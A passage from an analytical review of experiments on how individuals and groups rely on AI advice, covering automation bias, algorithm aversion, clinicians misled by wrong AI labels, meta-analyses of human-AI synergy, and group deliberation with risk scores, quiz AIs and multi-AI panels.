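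That is an impression, though the researchers could have calculated a number from the trial data. They knew both the computer's most probable diagnosis and the final diagnosis in 5,739 cases, and the computer was wrong in 1,828 of them. They do not report how often the doctor had made the same wrong diagnosis. Even that count would have included doctors who reached the wrong diagnosis on their own, since nobody recorded what the doctors thought before they saw the output.

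The other studies could not have detected over-reliance. Yu and colleagues tested MYCIN's prescriptions without giving them to a doctor. Gill asked whether companies still used their systems, and a company that followed bad advice every day would have said yes. When a system had few users, few people had the chance to over-rely on it. XCON was the most heavily used, but its mistakes were usually easy to notice because a missing part delayed the installation and someone at Digital had to find out why. Mistakes in a computer's medical advice could be harder to notice, since a patient given the wrong antibiotic might recover anyway or die of something that looked like the disease.

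## Experiments on single decision-makers

Psychologists and computer scientists have run hundreds of experiments on people using AI, mostly one person at a time. An experimenter can decide when the tool will be wrong. They can also record what people think before they see its answer, which the expert-system researchers seldom did. Two early lines of work gave the field its main ideas.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

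Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave students a simulated flight task in which they monitored gauges. Some students also had an automated aid that reported events and recommended actions. The aid was highly reliable but not perfect, while the gauges were always right. When the aid did not report an event, students with the aid missed the event more often than students without it (*omission errors*). Students with the aid also followed recommendations that the gauges contradicted (*commission errors*). Recent medical experiments deal mostly with commission errors, because their tools give an answer for every case.

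In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to forecast outcomes such as the success of business-school students. Participants chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, usually their own. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen its errors, chose it less often than those who had not. This happened even when they had also seen it outperform the human.

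Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported the reverse in *Algorithm Appreciation*. Their participants estimated quantities, such as a person's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise their answers. They moved further towards the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from people. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) puts the average weight on advice in Logg's experiments at about 0.45, compared with the 0.3 typical of advice in general.

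The two papers' results conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm fail, and the people in Dietvorst's experiments who had not seen the model perform were also fairly willing to use it. People seem to avoid algorithms largely because they have seen them make mistakes.

The experiments also measured reliance differently. Dietvorst's participants had to rely wholly on the model or wholly on a human, while Logg's could move their estimates part of the way towards the algorithm's. Someone who gives an algorithm a weight of 0.45 still gives their own estimate 0.55, and might well choose their own if forced to pick one. The same attitude would count as appreciation in Logg's experiment and aversion in Dietvorst's. Logg and colleagues found that participants preferred the algorithm less strongly when the alternative was their own judgement instead of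 a stranger's.

People also become warier as they give up more control. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, offered 121 people a choice of AI advisers for everyday moral dilemmas. Participants rejected every adviser in 12% of choices about which one to consult, and in 38% of choices about which one could act on their behalf. The choices were hypothetical and the dilemmas had no agreed answer, so the results can't show that anyone refused good advice.

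### Physicians who kept following a wrong label

Physicians tested by Vinas and colleagues kept giving a drug more often to patients whom an AI had labelled "highly sensitive" to it, despite having plenty of opportunity to see that the AI was wrong. In the first experiment, each of 105 physicians saw 60 patients one at a time, half labelled "highly sensitive" and half "less sensitive". The physicians decided whether to treat each patient, then learned whether the patient had recovered. In both groups, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating for both groups was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates. The physicians' average rating was 51 for the "less sensitive" patients and 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" ones.

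The physicians' choices helped to hide the AI's mistake. Because they treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and only 56% of the others, about 65% of the first group would have recovered and about 48% of the second. Anyone who compared only these recovery rates would have concluded that the label was right. To see the error, a physician had to compare treated patients across the two groups, and untreated patients separately, but only about three of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive went untreated.

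That excuse is weaker in the second experiment, in which 118 other physicians tested a drug that did nothing. Seventy per cent of patients recovered with or without it, in both the "highly sensitive" and "less sensitive" groups. The physicians still treated 78% of the first group and 37% of the second, and rated the drug at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively, when the correct answer was zero. A typical physician left about 19 "less sensitive" patients untreated and saw about 13 of them recover anyway.

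Psychologists call the belief that a useless drug works a *causal illusion*. It can occur without AI, and it is common when people often take a treatment and often get better. Vinas and colleagues had run an earlier version with lay internet users, without describing the classification as AI-based, and found the same pattern. An official-looking label from any source might therefore have had much the same effect. Nobody told the physicians whether the classifier had been tested, and with no other information about the patients, many may have assumed that it had. That would make the label a sensible starting point, but it doesn't explain why seeing 60 outcomes didn't change their minds.

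### Correct judgements overturned in pathology

Because Vinas's physicians always saw the label first, nobody knows how many correct judgements it overturned. Rosbach and colleagues could count such reversals in their own study because they asked 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in the same 20 tissue images twice, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. Laboratories need this number because a genetic test on a sample with too few tumour cells can miss a mutation. An answer counted as correct if it and the true percentage were on the same side of 25%, which is the minimum for one common test. The AI was a working program that was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

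In 67 of the 560 judgements they made with the AI, the experts switched from their earlier answer to the AI's side of the 25% line. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 38. Rosbach and colleagues divide 38 by 560 to get an automation-bias rate of about 7%, similar to the 6% to 11% in an earlier review of other medical specialties. The 560 include cases where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so when the AI was wrong and the expert had been right, the expert must have been misled more than 7% of the time.

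The AI also made the experts' estimates more accurate on average. Without time pressure, their average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. An AI can bring most estimates slightly closer to the truth and still move more of them to the wrong side of the 25% line than to the right side. A laboratory that only needs to know whether a sample is good enough for testing would care more about which side of the line an estimate falls on.

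No control group judged the images twice without the AI. An expert who says 24% one day might say 27% a fortnight later unaided, so some of the 38 reversals and some of the 29 corrections may be ordinary inconsistency.

### Flawed advice from a language model

Language models give fluent arguments for their answers, which might make their mistakes harder to reject. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial held in Pakistan in 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. The experimenters gave half of the physicians unaltered recommendations and gave the other half recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

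Physicians who received unaltered AI advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received flawed advice on three of six cases averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, against 76.1% for the second group. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases with sound advice, the gap on the other three would be about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult the model.

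This shows that the quality of the advice mattered a great deal, even to trained physicians. It doesn't show whether bad advice made them perform worse than they would have alone, because no group worked without the model. The gap between the groups combines harm from the planted errors with help that the second group never received.

An earlier trial had a group without AI and found the opposite problem. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly gave some of 50 physicians access to a language model and left the rest with conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had it missed most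 of the possible gain.

This may be largely because the physicians in Pakistan could read a recommendation that somebody else had already obtained, whereas those in Goh's trial had to get useful answers out of the model themselves. Goh's physicians may therefore have missed some of the gain because they asked the model poor questions, not because they rejected good advice. The Pakistani physicians had also just spent 20 hours learning about these tools, which may have made them more willing to use one.

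### Expertise, time pressure and confidence

Experienced people usually resist wrong advice better, but not completely. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

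| Radiologists | Mammograms rated correctly, suggestion right | Mammograms rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists were at least as accurate as the others when the suggestion was right and far more accurate when it was wrong. Resisting all suggestions more would have made them less accurate when the AI was right, so they could partly tell good suggestions from bad. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a similar pattern in a study of nearly 800 people, from lay people to primary care physicians, who used a dermatology AI. Clinical training greatly reduced the influence of the AI's wrong explanations but did not eliminate it.

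Experience does not always help people judge when to follow an AI's advice. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 online workers to judge whether examples of praise for students were effective, with and without suggestions from GPT-4 that were right 80% of the time. Without the suggestions, the tutors were right in 69.6% of cases and the online workers in 71.4%, so the tutors' training gave them no advantage. With the suggestions, the tutors reached only 70.3% and the online workers 74.2%. Either group could have scored 80% by always agreeing with GPT-4.

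The tutors went along with 66% of the AI's wrong answers and the online workers with 75.5%. Chen and colleagues found that, without seeing any AI answer, tutors got such items wrong 51.6% of the time and online workers 53.6%. The AI therefore added about 14 percentage points of error for the tutors and 22 for the online workers. The tutors' greater independence protected them a little when the AI was wrong, but it also led them to override correct suggestions. In one of Logg's experiments, national security professionals who made forecasts for a living also discounted the algorithm's advice, which made their forecasts less accurate.

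An organisation therefore can't assume that its senior staff will be the best judges of a tool. In both cases, people with professional experience relied less on advice but were no better at choosing which advice to refuse. The radiologists' experience probably helped because it had made them better at reading mammograms.

Time pressure did not change how often the AI misled the pathologists in the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, which set a ten-second countdown for half of the images in each round. The pathologists changed a correct judgement to a wrong one after seeing the AI's estimate 19 times in 280 with the countdown and 19 times in 280 without it. They relied on the AI slightly more when hurried, with an average reliance of 0.54 instead of 0.48 on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting its estimate). When the AI misled them, their estimates were also further from the truth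 under time pressure, by 27.8 points on average instead of 19.4, but 19 cases in each condition are too few to be sure of that difference. Some earlier experiments had found more reliance under time pressure and others less.

Time pressure can also lead people to over-rely on a tool that is already open but to skip one that isn't. The pathologists working against a countdown got the AI's estimate without any effort, so relying on it was the quickest way to finish. The Leeds doctors had to enter a patient's details first, so a busy doctor could save time by skipping the program.

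In the study by Rosbach and colleagues, pathologists who had been more confident in their unaided estimates relied slightly less on the AI, though this result was only borderline statistically significant. Those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more. Because the study asked for confidence ratings after each answer, it can't show whether confidence led pathologists to follow the AI or whether they felt confident because their answer matched the AI's.

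General attitudes to AI have mattered in some experiments but not in others. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) showed 295 people 80 faces, half of them synthetic, with guidance that was right only half the time, no better than chance. Among those who believed the guidance came from an AI, people with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones. Trust in other people made no difference among those who believed the guidance came from humans. In Vinas's first experiment, by contrast, neither attitudes to AI nor the perceived reliability of the classifier predicted how often physicians gave the drug.

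This may be because Pearson's participants could examine the faces and decide for themselves, whereas Vinas's physicians knew nothing about a new patient except the label, so even a sceptic had little else to go on. Questionnaires about attitudes may predict behaviour only where people have their own evidence to compare with the machine's.

### Does a person with AI beat the better of the two?

Individual experiments can find either too much reliance or too little, so reviewers have combined them to ask how people with AI perform overall. Reviewers can look for *augmentation*, where a person with AI does better than a person alone, or *synergy*, where the pair also does better than the AI alone. An organisation that is free to give a decision to whichever is better, the person or the AI, needs synergy to justify using both. One that must leave the decision to a person, for legal or ethical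 reasons, may care only about augmentation.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for generative AI, with an almost entirely new set of studies. Both reviews report results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. A *g* of 0.53 means the average person with AI would score higher than about 70% of people without it.

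| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Person with AI, compared with person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Results behind the last comparison | 370 | 171 |

People with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. The loss looks larger in the newer review, but the margins of error overlap, so this isn't evidence that combinations have become worse. The newer estimate also rests on only 54 experiments, because most researchers did not test the AI by itself. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed eight outlying experiments, the loss shrank to −0.20. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers. A second model, from a different company, agreed with 90% of the initial screening decisions and 83% of the decisions made after reading the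 papers in full.

The comparison is demanding because reviewers know which of the two did better, while an employer has to choose before the results are in.

In the 2024 review, the result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (+0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one earlier experiment. When classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%.

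Someone who switched at random between their own answer and the AI's would score between the two. People could reach the 69% for hotel reviews by following the AI in a random 78% of cases. Reaching the 90% for birds requires some skill in choosing when to follow it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves, which fits the contrast between the radiologists and the tutors. This explanation also implies that synergy will become harder to achieve as AI overtakes people at more tasks.

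How people work with the AI may also matter. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, the AI gave input and a person then made the final decision. In the 2026 review, having people and AI handle different parts of a task was associated with better results, though the reviewers warn that such comparisons do not establish causes. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports gains of 16 to 24 percentage points over people working alone when people could converse with a model, even one that scored below the typical person. Vaccaro and colleagues would call these gains augmentation rather than synergy. In a second dataset, where the AI only gave advice, people gained nothing on the questions it got wrong.

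Another objection is that participants have little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review. The typical study had one session, no practice and about 30 decisions, and never showed participants the correct answers. When participants saw the AI's explanations but not the correct answers, they and the AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31). When they saw both, the estimate was positive (+0.30), but too uncertain to rule out zero. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so those that gave it may have differed in other ways.

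The physicians in Vinas's study received feedback after every patient and still failed to learn. That feedback was much less informative than a correct answer, though, because they couldn't tell from a recovery whether the drug had caused it. Berger and colleagues note that learning suffers when feedback is noisy or delayed, and feedback in medicine is often both.

### Compulsory advice, planted errors and absent colleagues

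Most of these experimenters showed participants the AI's answer whether they wanted it or not. This made disuse impossible, so the results apply only to people who have already opened the tool. The trial in Pakistan is a partial exception because physicians could choose whether to consult the AI. Even there, the recommendations were ready to read, and the physicians knew they were in a study of AI.

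The tools also made mistakes unusually often. Experimenters need many errors to measure how people respond to them, but the overall harm depends on the error rate. In Dratsch's experiment, inexperienced radiologists were 60 percentage points less accurate when the suggestion was wrong. With errors in 30% of cases, their overall accuracy would be 18 points lower than with a tool that is always right. With errors in 5% of cases, it would be three points lower if they reacted to each error in the same way. But people who rarely see a tool fail may stop checking it, so each error could do more harm.

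Deferring to the tool may also be more reasonable than it looks. A radiologist who knew nothing about the AI and saw it read the first ten mammograms correctly could reasonably put its chance of being right on the next one at 11 in 12, or about 92%, using a standard rule of thumb that adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. The radiologists themselves were right only roughly 80% of the time, even when the AI's suggestions were correct. The experiment's design therefore partly caused the early trust, although that trust should have weakened as the AI made more errors.

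*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports less alarming evidence about one form of over-reliance, from a randomised trial of a chatbot called PreA in real consultations. The researchers checked whether doctors were copying PreA's assessments into their notes. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had PreA's help from those of doctors who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the test could easily miss a few cases in which a doctor adopted a wrong diagnosis.

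Participants worked without colleagues, so these experiments can't show whether a second person would have caught the mistake or repeated it. Vinas's physicians were anonymous and treated imaginary patients, yet they still followed the label, so over-reliance doesn't require group pressure or fear of blame. Either could still reduce or increase it at work, where the physicians may also have learned to defer.

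## Experiments on groups that decide together

Researchers began comparing groups with individuals long before language models, using advice from other people and cockpit automation.

### Pairs and flight crews

In *The Cost of Collaboration*, Minson and Mueller (2012) asked people, working alone or in pairs, to estimate percentages, such as the share of households with pets. Participants then saw another person's or pair's estimates and could revise their own. Pairs gave this advice less weight than individuals did, apparently because they were more confident. But the pairs' first estimates were not significantly more accurate, and any small advantage disappeared once everyone had seen the advice. Minson and Mueller concluded that collaboration makes people too resistant to outside views.

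Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2013) replied that pairs ought to give advice less weight. If all opinions are equally good, an individual with one adviser should give the advice a weight of one half, and a pair with one adviser should give it a third. The ideal weight for a pair is therefore two-thirds of that for an individual, roughly the ratio in the original data. Minson and Mueller answered that this holds only if the partners' opinions are independent. Their pairs had talked before either member wrote anything down, so one partner's estimate may have anchored the other's.

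A replication with 299 students suggests that pairs do not take this problem into account. Individuals gave advice an average weight of 0.36 and pairs gave it 0.23, again about two-thirds as much. Pairs also gave advice less weight than individuals did (0.27 against 0.39) on questions where nearly everybody errs in the same direction and partners' errors therefore barely cancel out. Pairs seem to apply a general belief that two heads are better than one, whether or not it is true of the question they are answering.

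Pilots, by contrast, tended to rely too much on automation. In *Aircrews and Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (2001) tested professional two-person crews in a flight simulator. Automation bias persisted, as it had in earlier experiments with lone pilots and with student crews. Having a second crew member did little to reduce it when both were watching the same automated display. After a false engine-fire warning, crew members remembered supporting signs that had never appeared.

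### Groups and individuals with a risk score

Chiang and colleagues were the first to directly compare how groups and individuals take advice from an AI model. They recruited online workers in the United States to predict whether defendants from Broward County, Florida, would reoffend within two years. Participants saw each defendant's age, race, criminal record and current charge, along with a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial program that several states have used. Of the 326 participants, 93 worked alone and 233 in 92 groups, which discussed each case in a chatroom and had to reach a unanimous decision.

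Everyone first practised on eight defendants and learned how often they and COMPAS had been right. They then judged six more without feedback, earning 40 cents for each correct answer.

| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with COMPAS | 60% | 73% |
| Followed its wrong predictions | 53% | 68% |
| Refused its correct predictions | 37% | 24% |
| Decisions right | 55.3% | 57.8% |

Groups followed COMPAS more often than individuals did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. All three differences in reliance were statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy was not. Discussion did not make people better at choosing when to follow COMPAS. Individuals followed its correct predictions 10 percentage points more often than its wrong ones, while for groups the gap was only 8 points.

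Groups and individuals were similarly accurate in large part because COMPAS was right about only 56.7% of the defendants in the pool. The good and bad advice that groups accepted therefore nearly cancelled out. At these rates of acceptance, groups' extra reliance makes them more accurate than individuals whenever a tool is right more than about 54% of the time. With a tool that is right 90% of the time, individuals would be right in 61% of cases and groups in 72%, though people would probably behave differently with a better tool.

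In the chat logs, many groups opened with COMPAS's prediction, and a typical first message was "I agree with the machine prediction". Other members first argued from the defendant's record and then cited the program as support. Some groups used it as a tiebreaker. In one group of three, a member thought a man who had stolen a car might reoffend, and another disagreed. The third wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." The first member gave way, although they had pointed out at another time that the machine had often been wrong in practice.

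A rough calculation shows how much tiebreaking could matter. Suppose each member is inclined to agree with COMPAS 60% of the time, like the people working alone, and independently of the others. Groups of three that follow their majority would then agree with COMPAS 64.8% of the time. Groups of two would split in 48% of cases (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). If they settled every split in favour of COMPAS, they would override it only when both members disagreed, so they would agree with it 84% of the time. Chiang's experiment had 49 groups of three and 43 of two, so the average across groups would be 74%, close to the 73% in the table. The same method predicts that groups would follow 65% of the wrong predictions and reject 23% of the correct ones, which is also close to what happened. If pairs had settled their splits by tossing a coin, overall agreement would have been only 63%.

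The close fit may be partly luck. Two people looking at the same defendant tend to agree, so pairs would split less often than the calculation assumes. Groups of three also used the tiebreaker, as the group quoted above shows.

One result also counts against the idea that groups use COMPAS as a tiebreaker. Before the experiment, everyone judged eight defendants without AI, which showed how much race and the seriousness of the charge influenced them. The 13 groups in which no two members had similar leanings agreed with COMPAS in 60% of cases, compared with 75% for the other 79 groups, even though they should have disagreed more and used the tiebreaker more. These 13 groups were also probably mostly pairs, because a group of three qualified only if all three members differed from one another. Chiang and colleagues warn against reading much into an exploratory comparison with so few diverse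 groups. They suggest that groups defer to the AI when members disagree but hold weak opinions, and override it when one member has a strong opinion.

The logs also include an example of a strong opinion swaying a group. One member said that a defendant with a single prior offence "could go either way" and noted that COMPAS had predicted he would reoffend. Another objected that the prior offence was a juvenile one, and the rest of the group came to agree. When groups correctly overruled COMPAS, their members rated their confidence at 4.09 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.81 for people working alone, who had nobody to agree with them.

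### Credit and responsibility

At the end, participants saw the true outcomes and divided the credit or responsibility for each decision between themselves, COMPAS and any teammates. For correct decisions, people working alone gave themselves 10% more than an equal share and COMPAS 11% less. Group members gave themselves almost exactly an equal share and COMPAS 4% less. The difference came mainly from cases where COMPAS was right.

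Chiang and colleagues found no significant difference in how individuals and groups divided responsibility for wrong decisions, so groups did not appear to blame the machine more. But an equal share of the blame is a half for someone working alone and a third for someone in a group, because teammates take a share too. Each group member took less of the blame, even though the machine's relative share hardly changed. That could make people less careful about checking advice, or more willing to speak against it. The experiment cannot show which, because the participants were anonymous strangers with 40 cents at stake.

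The comparison had other weaknesses. The researchers moved 22 people to the individual arm because no group formed for them within five minutes, and many groups had only two members because someone had dropped out or been inactive. Both changes undermine the random assignment, although people in the two arms had performed similarly in practice. The task was also very hard. In a pilot without AI, people were right about these defendants only 47.5% of the time, which is worse than chance, so both individuals and groups had good reason to defer to the AI.

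### Student groups with logic puzzles

Groups resisted wrong advice better in a small experiment with logic puzzles. In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues tested 46 master's students, 22 of them alone and the rest in groups of four. The "AI" was a mock-up with scripted answers and explanations. Its answers to the first nine puzzles were correct, to build trust, but six of its last ten were wrong.

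All the students first wrote down their own answer to each puzzle. Those working alone then saw the AI's answer and made a final choice. Some groups saw the AI's answer and then had two minutes to discuss it. The other groups talked for a minute and agreed on an answer, then saw the AI's answer and had another minute to reconsider.

| | Final answers right |
|---|---|
| Students working alone with the AI | 69% |
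| Groups that saw the AI's answer before talking | 79% |
| Groups that talked before seeing the AI's answer | 75% |
| The AI itself | 68% |

Groups were significantly less likely than individuals to switch from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one, but about as likely as individuals to reject the AI's correct answers.

How Natali and colleagues defined a group's first answer may explain part of this. For groups that talked first, they used the answer the group had agreed on. For the others, they combined the four members' private answers, giving more weight to confident ones. In either case, when the first answer was correct, several members usually held it before they dealt with the AI's wrong one, so the group was harder to shift than one person would be. That is an advantage of having colleagues, but counting votes could provide much of it without any discussion.

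In Natali and colleagues' experiment, the combined private answers of the groups that talked first contained 38 errors. Discussion reduced these to 32, and seeing the AI's answer, followed by another minute of talk, reduced them to 19. These counts suggest that deliberation with peers was not the most powerful aid to performance, although Natali and colleagues describe it that way.

Talking before seeing the AI's answer seemed to make groups more independent of it. These groups were misled less often than groups that saw the answer first, but they also rejected more correct advice. Natali and colleagues suspect that members stopped paying attention to the AI's advice once they had agreed among themselves. These groups also had half as much time to consider the advice.

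### Quiz teams with two AI teammates

*AI, Take the Wheel* reports a tournament in which 23 experienced quiz players formed nine teams and chose AI teammates from a pool of 16. On some questions, a team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AIs with confidence scores and explanations, and then made a final choice. The teams were right 42.8% of the time before seeing the AIs' answers and 81.7% afterwards. Picking one of the two AIs at random would have been right 59.4% of the time, and always picking the better one 77.6%.

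The teams missed 3.9% of their chances for help and were misled in 1.7% of the cases where they were initially right. These rates are low partly because most of the cases were easy to get right. At least one AI supported 604 of the 666 initially correct answers, and the teams abandoned only three of those. When neither AI supported them, they abandoned 8 of 62 correct answers, or 12.9%. This rate is more fairly compared with the 35.4% for the physicians using CORA, who also had a correct answer and faced advice against it. The quiz teams still did better, but they were experts at a different task.

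About half of the help that teams missed also came from one situation, in which one AI repeated the team's wrong answer while the other gave the right one. This happened in 31 cases, and the teams kept their wrong answer in 20 of them. When they had felt confident at the start, they kept it in 17 of 21 cases. An AI that makes the same mistake as its team can therefore do more harm than one that makes a different mistake, because the team treats its agreement as confirmation. These numbers are small, and the cases behind the two headline rates add up to 1,664, more than the 1,440 decisions the study reports, so the exact percentages need caution.

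When players had no answer or felt unsure, they adopted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time. But they became better at choosing between their two AI teammates. When the AIs disagreed, teams picked the correct one 27% of the time in the early rounds and 75% in the later ones. Unlike Chiang's groups, these teams were playing for points and saw how each AI performed over many questions.

The tournament also let teams stop using a tool, which few experiments allow. On buzzer questions, an AI could answer before its human teammates, and a wrong answer shut out the whole team. Players could mute it for the rest of the game but would still see its suggestions on the discussion questions. The researchers estimated that muting gained points for eight of the nine teams. Most muting (73%) came later than ideal. When teams muted too early, it was about ten questions too soon in a 20-question game. The one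 team that lost points was a strong team that muted too readily.

No players competed alone in this tournament, so it cannot show whether teams rely on AI better than individuals do.

### Teams whose members know different things

Members of a committee often hold different information, and the best choice may be clear only when they combine it. Psychologists study this with a *hidden profile* task. In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) asked 81 student teams to choose the best of four candidates for a job as an airline pilot. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good points and six bad ones.

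Every member knew the same 16 facts, which included all the good points of the three weaker candidates and none of their bad ones. The other 24 facts were split evenly among the three members, so each had eight that nobody else knew. Members who relied only on the shared facts would choose a weaker candidate.

Some teams had three people and no AI. Others had three people and a chatbot, Alex, that had all 40 facts and recommended the best candidate. In the remaining teams, Alex took the place of the third person, had only that person's share of the facts and recommended a wrong candidate. Nobody told the teams how many of the facts Alex had.

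| Team | Chose the best candidate | Followed Alex's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Three people, no AI | 7 of 25 (28%) | – |
| Three people, fully informed AI | 19 of 28 (68%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| Two people, partly informed AI | 8 of 28 (29%) | 9 of 22 (41%) |

Choosing at random would have been right 25% of the time, so the human teams gained almost nothing from their discussions. They mentioned only 39% of the facts that only one member held, and 23 of the 25 teams chose someone at least one member had preferred beforehand. The fully informed AI got many teams to change their minds, but it did so by giving them the whole answer.

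The partly informed AI recommended the wrong candidate, but it had eight true facts that its teams needed. The best response was to use the facts and ignore the recommendation. Most of the teams did reject the recommendation, but they usually chose another wrong candidate. The usual measures of reliance don't capture this problem, because counting only whether teams followed the AI would score these rejections as good judgement. In all eight teams that succeeded, at least one person had already preferred the best candidate.

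These teams also questioned the chatbot more often and trusted it less, at 3.21 out of 5 compared with 3.47. Zercher and colleagues argue that people distrusted its facts because nobody else on the team could confirm them. When the chatbot had all the information, each fact it listed was familiar to at least one person. This explanation is plausible, but the teams with the partly informed AI also had one person fewer, and they may have noticed that its recommendation was poor. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, an early model, so the results are better evidence of how teams handle incomplete knowledge than of what current systems could contribute.

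### Several AI advisers at once

Pressure to conform can also come from a group of machines. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, people who heard a group of strangers unanimously give an obviously wrong answer repeated it in about 37% of trials. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested whether a panel of AIs has a similar effect. Its 348 participants worked alone, so it studied groups of advisers rather than groups of decision-makers.

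Each participant made 50 predictions about one subject: a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. They answered, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and answered again. Each AI was right 70% of the time, slightly above the participants' own average of 64%.

With three AIs instead of one, accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% for income and from 64% to 68% for dating, but did not change significantly for reoffending. Five AIs were not significantly better than one on any subject. How the panel divided mattered more than its size. The table shows how often participants who disagreed with the AI, or with the majority of the panel, switched to its answer.

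| Subject | One AI | Five AIs, unanimous | Four against one | Three against two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 54% | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Reoffending | 33% | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Dating | 43% | 65% | 42% | 28% |

Unanimous AI panels persuaded people even when the panels were wrong. On the income task, participants who had the right answer kept it 21% of the time when all three AIs were wrong, but 60% of the time when one AI agreed with them. One AI's agreement also raised the rate from 42% to 75% on the reoffending task and from 32% to 65% on the dating task. A single dissenting AI therefore gave people much of the protection that a devil's advocate is meant to provide. Other researchers have deliberately given an AI that role.

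Some of this is reasonable, because agreement is evidence. If five advisers are each right 70% of the time and err independently, a four-to-one majority is right 93% of the time. A three-to-two majority is right only 70% of the time, like a single adviser, because opposing votes cancel out. Yet participants switched to a three-to-two majority's answer less often than to a single AI's on all three subjects, and their accuracy did not improve after seeing such a split. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion and hesitation.

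However, the advisers were decision trees (simple models that reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions) trained on the same 500 cases, so they were not independent and probably shared many mistakes. Their agreement was therefore weaker evidence than the calculation implies, and when they disagreed, the case may have been hard for all of them. Participants could not have known this. Someone who consults several chatbots at work faces the same problem, since the chatbots may have learned from much the same data.

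Some participants reasoned that a majority was more likely to be right, while others reported feeling pressured. Giving the AIs human faces, names and a conversational tone did not significantly change accuracy or how often people followed them.

### What could reconcile the results

The timing of the advice may explain most of the findings. Minson and Mueller's pairs, Natali's students, the quiz teams and Zercher's students all formed an opinion before they saw the advice, and they were often willing to reject it. Chiang's participants saw the machine's answer before giving their own, and the pilots worked with automation running throughout.

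Chiang's groups relied on COMPAS more than individuals did, but both saw its prediction first, so order alone cannot explain the difference. A group can also exaggerate whatever its members already lean towards. If three members each have a 60% chance of siding with the machine and decide independently, the majority will side with it about 65% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority will do so about 35% of the time. Seeing the advice first makes members lean towards the machine, and deciding as a group strengthens that leaning. When members commit to their own answers first, deciding as a group makes them more likely to keep those answers, even wrong ones.

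Natali and colleagues varied whether groups of students discussed a puzzle before or after seeing the AI's advice. Every student wrote a private answer first, so the experiment did not include groups that saw the advice before anyone had thought about the puzzle, which is how many tools present their output at work.

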